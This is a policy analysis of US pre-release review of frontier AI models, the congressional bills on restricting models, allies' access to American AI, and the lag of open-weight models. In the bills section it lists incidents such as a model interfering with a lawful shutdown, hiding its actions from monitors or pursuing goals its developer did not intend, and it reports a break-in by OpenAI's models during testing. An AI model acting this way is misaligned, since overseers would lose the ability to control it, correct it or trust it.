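Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June but called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and what law lets officials demand changes to a model, even informally, while threatening export controls. The second question applies directly to the unlisted changes that OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 during its review.

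The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's complaint in June was also partly about procedure, because the Commerce Department's letter did not explain the security concern.

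A good statute would achieve little if the agency applying it lacked staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the classified test, has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials. The White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The centre, a law and policy institute, notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them. A permanent licensing power would go well beyond the temporary power that the Center for American Progress proposes.

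The most detailed proposal comes from De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks review before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical details should stay classified. She would judge any framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

1. **What makes a model covered?** Officials should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict the answer before training ends.
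2. **How long can a review last?** There should be a maximum period, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give reasons.
3. **Who gets early access?** Roughly 100 organisations had it in August, under criteria that officials had not published.
4. **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** It should get a written explanation, a stated way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
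5. **What will the public learn?** At a minimum, officials should publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

The default in the second answer would make the biggest difference. At present, a company that hears nothing from officials has reason to wait, so delay does the government little harm. Under De Mooy's rule, officials would have to act and explain themselves to keep a model off the market. A short-staffed agency could, however, miss the deadline on a dangerous model. De Mooy would allow a limited delay to gather more evidence, which addresses that problem but gives officials an exception they could overuse.

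### Critics who want no approval power

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, published its objection on 7 May, when the White House was still considering a review process. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that once the government can block a company's revenue, officials can extract concessions. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

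Loesel's main evidence comes from China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services. By his account, regulators designed these as light requirements but later turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values".

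The example shows how a registration rule can become a veto, but China's government already censored the internet and faces no independent courts. An American company can sue, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's ban. But a lawsuit takes time, and a company about to launch a product may prefer to make the change officials want.

According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected a draft of Order 14409 that allowed 90 days for review because he feared it would hold back innovation, and the final order allowed 30. But his supporters are divided. In May, more than 60 of his allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios reported.

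The recorded delays are short, at thirteen days for the general release of GPT-5.6 and eighteen for the controls on Anthropic's models. Uncertainty may have done more harm. The five senators think the lack of a clear rule already slows companies down, and they warned that developers who cannot predict a restriction may postpone launches or move resources away from frontier work. Loesel fears that an approval rule would slow companies down too. A fixed deadline with release as the default would address much of the concern about delay, but it would not stop officials from seeking favours before the deadline.

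Loesel proposes that companies voluntarily give CAISI a few weeks with any model that has materially new capabilities. Order 14409 is similar on paper, since it is also voluntary and limits early access to 30 days. But officials already hold other powers, as the June controls showed, and review would be truly voluntary only if a law limited those powers.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

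A licence is permission that a business must get before it acts, usually with a penalty for going ahead without it. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step in 2026 created such a system for frontier models but that the steps together did. Each is evidence of something narrower:

- The order of 12 June proved that officials could take a model off the market within hours. But Fable 5 was already on sale, and officials said they were responding to a jailbreak, not to a missing approval.
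- OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 proved that a company would hold back a finished product without a legal order. It did not prove why. OpenAI may have feared punishment, wanted goodwill or shared some of the officials' concerns.
- The reported "green light" for GPT-5.6 looks like permission, though the White House denied that it was.
- CNBC's report that officials were choosing early users would, if correct, extend their influence from the date of a launch to the list of customers.
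- The unpublished August framework is weak evidence of licensing, because a secret process can still be voluntary. The secrecy does prevent outsiders from checking.

Together, these steps supply both parts of a licence, the need for approval and the threat of punishment. OpenAI waited for officials to be satisfied, and Anthropic's experience showed what officials could do to a company that displeased them. Kessler connected the two when he told Congress that other developers now knew about his bureau's "tools". However, officials have not refused a release and then punished a company for going ahead.

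The administration's defenders can point to the order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement. That is a fair answer to the claim that the order itself created a licence, but the argument is about how officials have behaved.

They can also argue that companies cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models for testing since 2024, and Loesel notes that many other leading developers agreed to do so in early May 2026, before the order or the June controls. This is good evidence that developers will submit models for testing without a threat, but weaker evidence that they would delay a launch without one.

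Their third argument is that officials cannot publish a classified test. De Mooy replies that export controls for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because a company can look up a key length but has to measure a model's hacking ability. But a public description of the relevant level of ability would help, and OpenAI already uses one for its "Critical" level.

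"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. It is harder to say whether the term fits the autumn releases, because nobody outside the companies and the government knows whether the companies had to satisfy officials first.

### Whether secrecy favours large companies

In a September letter, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

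The unequal access to information is fairly well documented. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. However, some smaller companies did attend the August briefing, according to Forlini.

The harm to competition is less clear. Few small companies can afford to train the models that the framework reportedly covers. The companies known to have lost sales because of government action are Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest. A small developer would suffer mainly if it was approaching the frontier and could not tell investors when it might launch. A small security firm could also lose business if a larger competitor got a new model weeks earlier. Both effects are plausible, but neither the letter nor Stan gives an example of a company that has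 suffered them.

Large companies may also benefit from secrecy because customers and journalists would have no way to notice if a company dropped a safeguard it had agreed to in private. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in Rocco's *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark* that a rulebook can restrain companies only if outsiders know what it contains.

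### Which abuses have evidence behind them

In the best-known hypothetical example of abuse, from the Center for American Progress, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank also imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The government stake in OpenAI that Altman has discussed would create a different conflict of interest, because the state, not a president's relatives, would own it.

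Secret demands about models' permitted output are also hypothetical in the United States. The Center for American Progress finds them easy to imagine because Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". That order shows an interest in models' output, but it doesn't show that anyone has made a model's release depend on its output.

The evidence of retaliation is stronger. Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the appeals court majority in Washington read the Pentagon's motives differently in the parallel case. Both cases concerned government purchasing, and nobody has shown that the same hostility motivated the June order.

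There is also some evidence of private influence. The Brennan Center cites media reports that Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to hold back Order 14409 and dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days. If those reports are right, an outsider helped shape the rules, though in a direction that Loesel would probably welcome. The Brennan Center also says that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. The donations show that developers had a way to seek influence, but not that they bought any decision about a model.

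The lists of approved users are the hardest case to judge. Officials have reportedly approved organisations by name, and no evidence has emerged that they had political reasons for their choices. But without published criteria, an organisation that was left out could not tell whether officials had excluded it for security reasons or to favour a competitor.

### The bills before Congress

Two House bills would let an official restrict a model under stated conditions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of their broader Great American AI Act (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Senators are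 negotiating a separate bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes its terms, based on a Reuters report.

| Bill | Who could restrict a model | On what finding | For how long | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time, renewable | Hearing in the department; federal court in Washington after a final order | Introduced 23 July; in House committees in early September |
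| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, through the head of CISA | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Introduced 23 July |
| Great American AI Act | No blocking power among its main frontier provisions | None | None | None | Discussion draft from June |
| Senate draft | The government, to an extent still under discussion | The model is unsafe | Not reported | Federal court | No published text by mid-September |

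The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main frontier provisions of the draft Great American AI Act as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The FRONTIER Act keeps much of this. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards, and that organisation would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. But *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the new bill drops the whistleblower protection, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the government.

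The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons (including cyberweapons), serious harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

If the bill had been law on 12 June, Lutnick could still have acted that afternoon, but he would have had to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and state the conditions for lifting the order. Those requirements would have met Anthropic's complaint about the letter. He would also have had to offer a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why there was no time.

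Anthropic would have had poor options in court. It could have asked for a hearing at which Lutnick bore the burden of proof, but the department would have had 30 days to decide, and the controls lasted only 18. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order was retaliation would probably have had to wait. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued.

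The two sides would also have argued about the bill's definition. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker public models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. The definition requires weapons help that "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But the bill's exemption for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so another AI giving the same answer would not be enough to qualify.

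The clause most attractive to opponents of approval power makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might reach some informal pressure as well as formal orders. Officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, and a court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

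The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order, because a user's jailbreak would not normally count as a covered incident. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Office of Representative Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have happened already.

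The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The five senators say the July break-in by OpenAI's models happened during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the break-in took place outside the test. The bill would leave the decision to CISA, even though the agency has lost staff.

Neither House bill sets criteria for choosing early users, so De Mooy's third question would remain unanswered even if both passed. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the laws this provision targets.

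In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating in September over how much power to give the government and who should run safety tests. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

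## The case of countries that depend on American models

Governments outside the United States have no vote on the bills before Congress, although their hospitals, banks and security agencies use the models those bills would regulate. Analysts often call these countries middle powers, because they have large economies and diplomatic influence but no company that matches the American and Chinese leaders in AI. In early June their position seemed to be improving, as Anthropic had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off foreign access (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

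### What allies asked for

The European Union wanted Mythos partly to study the danger. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported on 16 June that no European bank had the model, although security experts believed it could make attacks on banks much worse.

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, while both Anthropic models were offline. At the opening dinner, delegates raised the matter with Lutnick, and they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' diplomatic sources said these partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved only companies, a French bank might get Mythos while the officials who supervise the bank did not.

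French President Emmanuel Macron pressed hardest for access. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) says he had already discussed options with Amodei. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026), France worried that the models could be misused, but also that allies would have to protect power, water and health networks without them.

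Newsday (2026) reports that Macron told reporters it was a "good thing" that US officials saw the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products were repeatedly switched on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz told The National (2026) and other media that the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe had to catch up.

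The summit produced no exemption. The leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). They were still discussing the trusted-partner scheme. In August, people briefed on Washington's review framework could not say whether foreign governments would qualify.

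When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the controls had ended, but Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over its foreign partners' access to Mythos. Stanciuc, writing two days before the summit, expected the official programme to barely mention the issue. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can match their adversaries' capabilities if they move first, but with Mythos they needed Washington's permission to do that. The United States has its own reason to give allies access, because allied armed forces share information and a break-in at one can expose the others.

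The EU made its most direct request in Washington. Pax Silica is an American initiative, announced in December 2025, to build an AI supply chain that does not rely on China. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes it as a trade in which allies offer chip manufacturing, minerals and advanced production in exchange for American software and AI infrastructure. The EU joined on 23 June, according to ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall*.

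France had held up the EU's membership until it received informal assurances that Europe would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Those controls matter to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, but went home without even an informal promise.

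### Britain, Canada, India and South Korea

Britain's skill at testing models gives American companies a reason to involve it early, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable, but that skill did not exempt British users from the June order. The National Cyber Security Centre has since launched Cyber Shield, a plan to use frontier AI in national defence, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. The plan would be hard to run if Britain lost access to the best models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help other middle powers work together.

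Cohere, one of the few notable AI developers outside the United States and China, is Canadian. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the G7 meeting that democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. The Canadian government set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024. Reiners writes that Canada and the EU now want to bargain with Washington together and look for alternatives. The June order also affected Canadians working for other countries' companies. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access.

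India had begun paying for domestic capacity well before June. In March 2024 its government approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, which includes subsidised computing for Indian developers. Companies have also announced three data-centre projects there, totalling 5 gigawatts. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a reading of Order 14409, the Indian analyst Reddy (2026) expects American control over access to tighten and to strengthen the case for sovereign AI.

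South Korea is trying to build its own models while keeping close ties with the United States. In 2025 its government chose five teams, one led by SK Telecom, to compete to build a national AI model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join a project to rival American AI, because they depend on the United States for security.

### Building models at home

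Leicht, an AI policy analyst, wrote *The Moonshot* in the week after the shutdown to work out what real independence would cost. No single middle power could pay for it, so he imagines the EU, Canada and Australia founding one company together, with other democracies free to join later. He puts the price at about $500 billion over four years and admits that parts of the estimate are guesswork:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
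|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Payments to regions, industries and workers, to keep voters' support | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers hired away from American companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Power plants, grid improvements and electricity | 13 |
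| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

The Canadian and Indian programmes together amount to less than 1 per cent of the total. Leicht thinks the company might release a frontier model about two years after launching, if everything went well.

The project would still depend on the United States at first, because it would need chips from Nvidia, an American company. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocked the sale. Once delivered, the chips would keep working even if Washington later opposed the project. He thinks governments are very unlikely to take this risk and will settle for deals on access.

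A cheaper option is a domestic model that stays some months behind the leaders. Leicht sees little strategic value in this. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models and they prove decisive, a weaker model will not help, and if Washington keeps selling them, a country can buy them. His argument does not address short interruptions like the one in June, when the models were unavailable for eighteen days. A weaker domestic model could keep essential services running during such an interruption.

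Two other proposals aim for roughly this. *Get over your X*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, proposes that the EU build "just enough" in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape its dependence. Lawfare published a proposal for "AI latency", which means keeping the people, shared computers and data needed to produce an adequate replacement quickly after a cut-off. Either would cost far less than matching the frontier. AI latency would still leave a gap before the replacement was ready, unless services could switch immediately to an open-weight model.

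The European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, which predates the June order by nine days, includes a proposed law that would steer sensitive public-sector cloud and AI work away from companies tied to countries outside the EU. ICLE objects that this could deprive governments of the best American AI where they need it most. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* points out that many of the package's measures are due to take effect only after Trump leaves office. Those measures will therefore come too late to protect Europe from his administration, though ECFR doubts that another president would behave very differently.

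### Bargaining for access

The best-known case for a bargain is Europe 2031, a fictional scenario by a group of investors, researchers and policy analysts in which Europe falls behind in AI and loses control of its future. Europe 2031 says Europe has little hope of competing in large language models. It proposes letting American companies build data centres in Europe, under European jurisdiction, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It also calls for European countries to pool their bargaining power with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and others.

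Computing capacity is central to their argument. Europe now hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing, and they want 15 per cent by 2031. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a world total of 373 gigawatts that year, so Europe would need about 55. It has about 2 gigawatts today and would reach 17.5 on current plans.

Frederike Kaltheuner calculates in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that running 55 gigawatts of data centres all year would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany used in 2024. She also expects the American companies to ask for tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power. Leicht's figures imply a price of about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the extra 38 gigawatts or so would cost about $1.9 trillion. Experienced American companies would build more cheaply and provide much of the money, which is the main advantage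 over building a European frontier lab.

Time is a bigger problem for this plan than money. In the forecast, most of the additional capacity opens only in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe had decided in 2026 to build it. Until then, Europe would be bargaining with sites and permits, which many other countries can also offer. The forecast lists over 23 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. According to the forecast, anyone would think twice about cutting off a continent with half the world's computing power. A continent with 15 per cent would have much less protection.

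Kaltheuner also doubts that a promise of access would survive a shortage. In the version of the scenario where Europe fails to build up any leverage, the United States rations AI by country in 2029 and halves Europe's allocation from American cloud companies. Leverage might have prevented this, but the Americans act because they are short of capacity, and a shortage would tempt them to break a promise too.

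Leicht puts more weight on factories, arguing in his essay "Alliance Engine" that allies with manufacturing capacity can "gain leverage over America's AI industry" (quoted in Caffarra (2026), *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*). American companies have the models, but industrial AI also needs the machines, process data and know-how that European manufacturers have. If each side came to depend on the other, American companies would have a commercial reason to oppose a cut-off. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the best outcome is an alliance-wide supply chain in which each country does what it is good at.

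This bargain could start sooner, because the factories already exist. It is less clear that it would restrain Washington. Leicht himself wrote in June that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration", although he still considers such deals the best available option. The June order supports his doubt, since officials issued it even though it hurt Anthropic and its American customers.

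Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, favours assets that are harder to replace. The argument depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, the United States can ration access and has reason to do so, and countries that control a bottleneck in the supply chain will do best.

ASML is Europe's clearest example of such a bottleneck, but Europe does not fully control it. Brookings, another think tank, notes that American export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. A country without a bottleneck could still offer one superpower's companies public data, energy or preferential treatment, a more modest course that Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes. For some countries, that would be an unacceptable loss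 of sovereignty.

### Refusing the bargain

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, argues in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that Leicht's plan would make Europe more dependent. She says that profits go to whichever side can more easily walk away, and that no contract survives once circumstances change. A useful industrial model would run on an American company's cloud and take in a manufacturer's designs, prices, customer contracts and correspondence, so after a few years the manufacturer could no longer easily leave.

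Suppose switching to another supplier would cost a customer €30 million. The AI company could then charge almost €30 million more over the life of the arrangement before leaving became worthwhile. A promise of fair terms would be hard to enforce over many years, because the product would keep changing in ways the contract did not cover. Caffarra cites Europe's experience with search engines and app stores as a precedent. European businesses built on them expecting fair treatment, but the owners took large fees and favoured their own products.

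Her argument is convincing for a factory tied to one model. It is weaker for a manufacturer that can keep its data in a portable form and run several models side by side, as many software companies could when they replaced Fable within days. But a second American supplier protects a customer only from price rises. If Washington restricted all American models at once, the customer would need one from another country.

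Caffarra therefore wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and questions whether its economy must run on American models. She points to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that have narrowed the gap with American ones. Europe could start using open-weight models quickly because they already exist, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. It would avoid the cost of training a frontier model, but would still have to buy chips and build data centres. It would also depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new models.

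Europe 2031 argues that this plan would leave Europe exposed. In its scenario, criminals get an open model as good as Mythos in 2027, and European organisations that have switched to weaker domestic AI suffer the worst attacks. The scenario is invented, but a country that chose weaker defensive tools would run a real risk. The founders of Aisle, a Czech security start-up, dispute that the tools must be weaker. Sedlák's *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím" Evropy* reports one founder's claim that Aisle often beats Mythos at finding unknown flaws while using open models that can run in Europe. Aisle sells this service, so its claim needs independent testing.

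Some European researchers reject the data-centre plan for other reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told a conference in Leuven that Europe should not copy America's huge autonomous models because of safety consequences. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that other researchers there thought American-owned data centres would undermine Europe's real sources of leverage.

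### Would Washington cut allies off on purpose?

The value of these plans depends on what Washington is likely to do. Europeans fear a "kill switch", meaning the American government's power to turn off technology that other countries rely on. Whiting wrote in *AI showdown at G7* (2026) that this fear had rarely felt more real than in June. Politicians from different parties shared it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those who called for European AI after the order.

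Before June, the European debate was mostly about cloud computing. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* refers to statements that American cloud services would keep running for at least six months after a cut-off, leaving time for diplomacy, whereas users of Fable and Mythos had only hours.

Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. He calls the June order a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak and says officials used the only tool they had. He argues that Washington could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without making some of its most profitable companies shut off their services. Leicht reached the same view within days of the shutdown and described the allies as "collateral damage" of a domestic policy.

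The details of the order support them. Coercion requires a demand, and nobody has reported that officials demanded anything from a foreign government in June. In fact, their demands were all to Anthropic:

| | What happened in June | What would point to coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost access | Everyone, including Americans, although the order named only foreign nationals | Countries in a dispute with Washington |
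| What officials wanted | Better safeguards and cooperation from Anthropic | A change in an ally's laws or policy |
| Warning to allies | None reported | A threat in advance, so that the ally could give way |
| How it ended | Anthropic added a classifier and made commitments | The ally made a concession |

But Washington can deliberately cut off allies' access without trying to coerce them. When Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos on 26 June, he approved American companies and federal agencies first. According to Sedlák, Washington had earlier tried to limit some European allies' purchases of Nvidia's best AI chips, and dropped the idea partly under Czech pressure. Officials may put Americans first because they worry about leaks to China or want their own defenders to have a head start. A cut-off for these reasons would do as much damage to a hospital in Lyon as one intended to punish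 France.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, thinks governments are wrong to seek independence. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he criticizes the idea, which he attributes to the United Nations, that every country should have its own computers, data and models. He pictures forty governments each paying for a national champion in a market too small to support it, all copying last year's technology. In his view, a country is sovereign if it can invent something new, and it should buy the rest from partners it trusts.

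Helberg's warning about duplication is sound, and Leicht's price list supports it. But Helberg deals mainly with growth and doesn't address what happens if a partner stops supplying. His example is 5G, the mobile network technology, for which American companies bought equipment from allies and concentrated on software. Network equipment keeps working for at least a while if relations worsen, whereas access to a hosted model can end the same day. The United States also barred equipment from the Chinese company Huawei because it did not trust the supplier, and Europeans who doubt Washington are applying the same test.

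Reiners wants the United States to guarantee Europeans access to its AI, because fear of a kill switch is pushing them towards the alternatives that Washington wants them to avoid. The refusal to give Viola such a guarantee is weak evidence of bad intentions, because few governments would promise to keep exporting a technology whose dangers they cannot predict. The formal controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, so Reiners's claim that American controls on frontier models have "only tightened" since the G7 is true only of the informal review of new models.

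A written guarantee would be good evidence if it were specific. It could require six months' notice for existing customers, as in the cloud debate, with an exception for emergencies. It could also promise that officials using the exception would treat customers in allied countries no worse than Americans. If Reiners is right about June, this second promise would constrain Washington little, since the emergency shut Americans out too. A president could still break the guarantee, but allies would notice, and breaking it would be harder if Congress had put it into law.

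Failing that, a second cut-off would provide the clearest evidence. If it followed a technical finding and officials exempted allies within days, the June cut-off would look like a mistake by an inexperienced administration. If it came during a trade dispute and ended when the ally gave way, it would show that the United States was willing to use access to its models to coerce allies.

### Europe's power over its own market

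The EU can also block Europeans' access to an American model. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

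The EU's powers under the AI Act are of limited use for getting access to American models. The EU could threaten to block Mythos, which could cost Anthropic a large market, but a block would also deny Europe the model it had asked for. The power to evaluate models seems closer to what the EU wanted in the spring, when it could not study Mythos. But the act covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it does not help with one that Washington or the developer keeps out of Europe. Strict enforcement might even give developers a reason to hold back their strongest models.

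The Commission may soon use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after the break-ins that both companies had disclosed. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the EU could not regulate the experiments that produced these break-ins, though it could still regulate the models that Europeans buy.

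The investigations could also test what Washington is willing to do. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 2023, the EU can restrict trade with a country that uses trade measures to force a change in European policy. The June order would not have qualified, because it demanded nothing of Europe, but a threat to withhold models unless the Commission dropped its investigations probably would qualify. The EU could then retaliate only if enough member states agreed, and in the Europe 2031 scenario the vote falls short.

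## Whether the restricted models can do what others cannot

American officials restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 mainly because they feared what hackers could do with them. That reason holds only while hackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. So far they have always gotten it within months, so the value of a restriction depends on how long that takes and how much defenders repair in the meantime.

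### How far behind other models are

The lag is the time between the first model to reach a certain level and the first model from another source to match it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first scored as high. By this method, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index where Claude Fable 5, released a week earlier, scored 60, so a short lag can still leave a large difference in ability.

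If a second American company catches up with the restricted models, officials can ask it to limit its release, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Defenders therefore most need to know how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones, and several groups measure that lag.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses one index for general ability and another for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI (2026), another government body, tested both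 hacking and general ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result.

| Source, 2026 | What the tests measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | The best since January | 4 months on average |
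| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | The best available | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, spring | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag run from three months to eight, partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the shorter lags may understate the gap.

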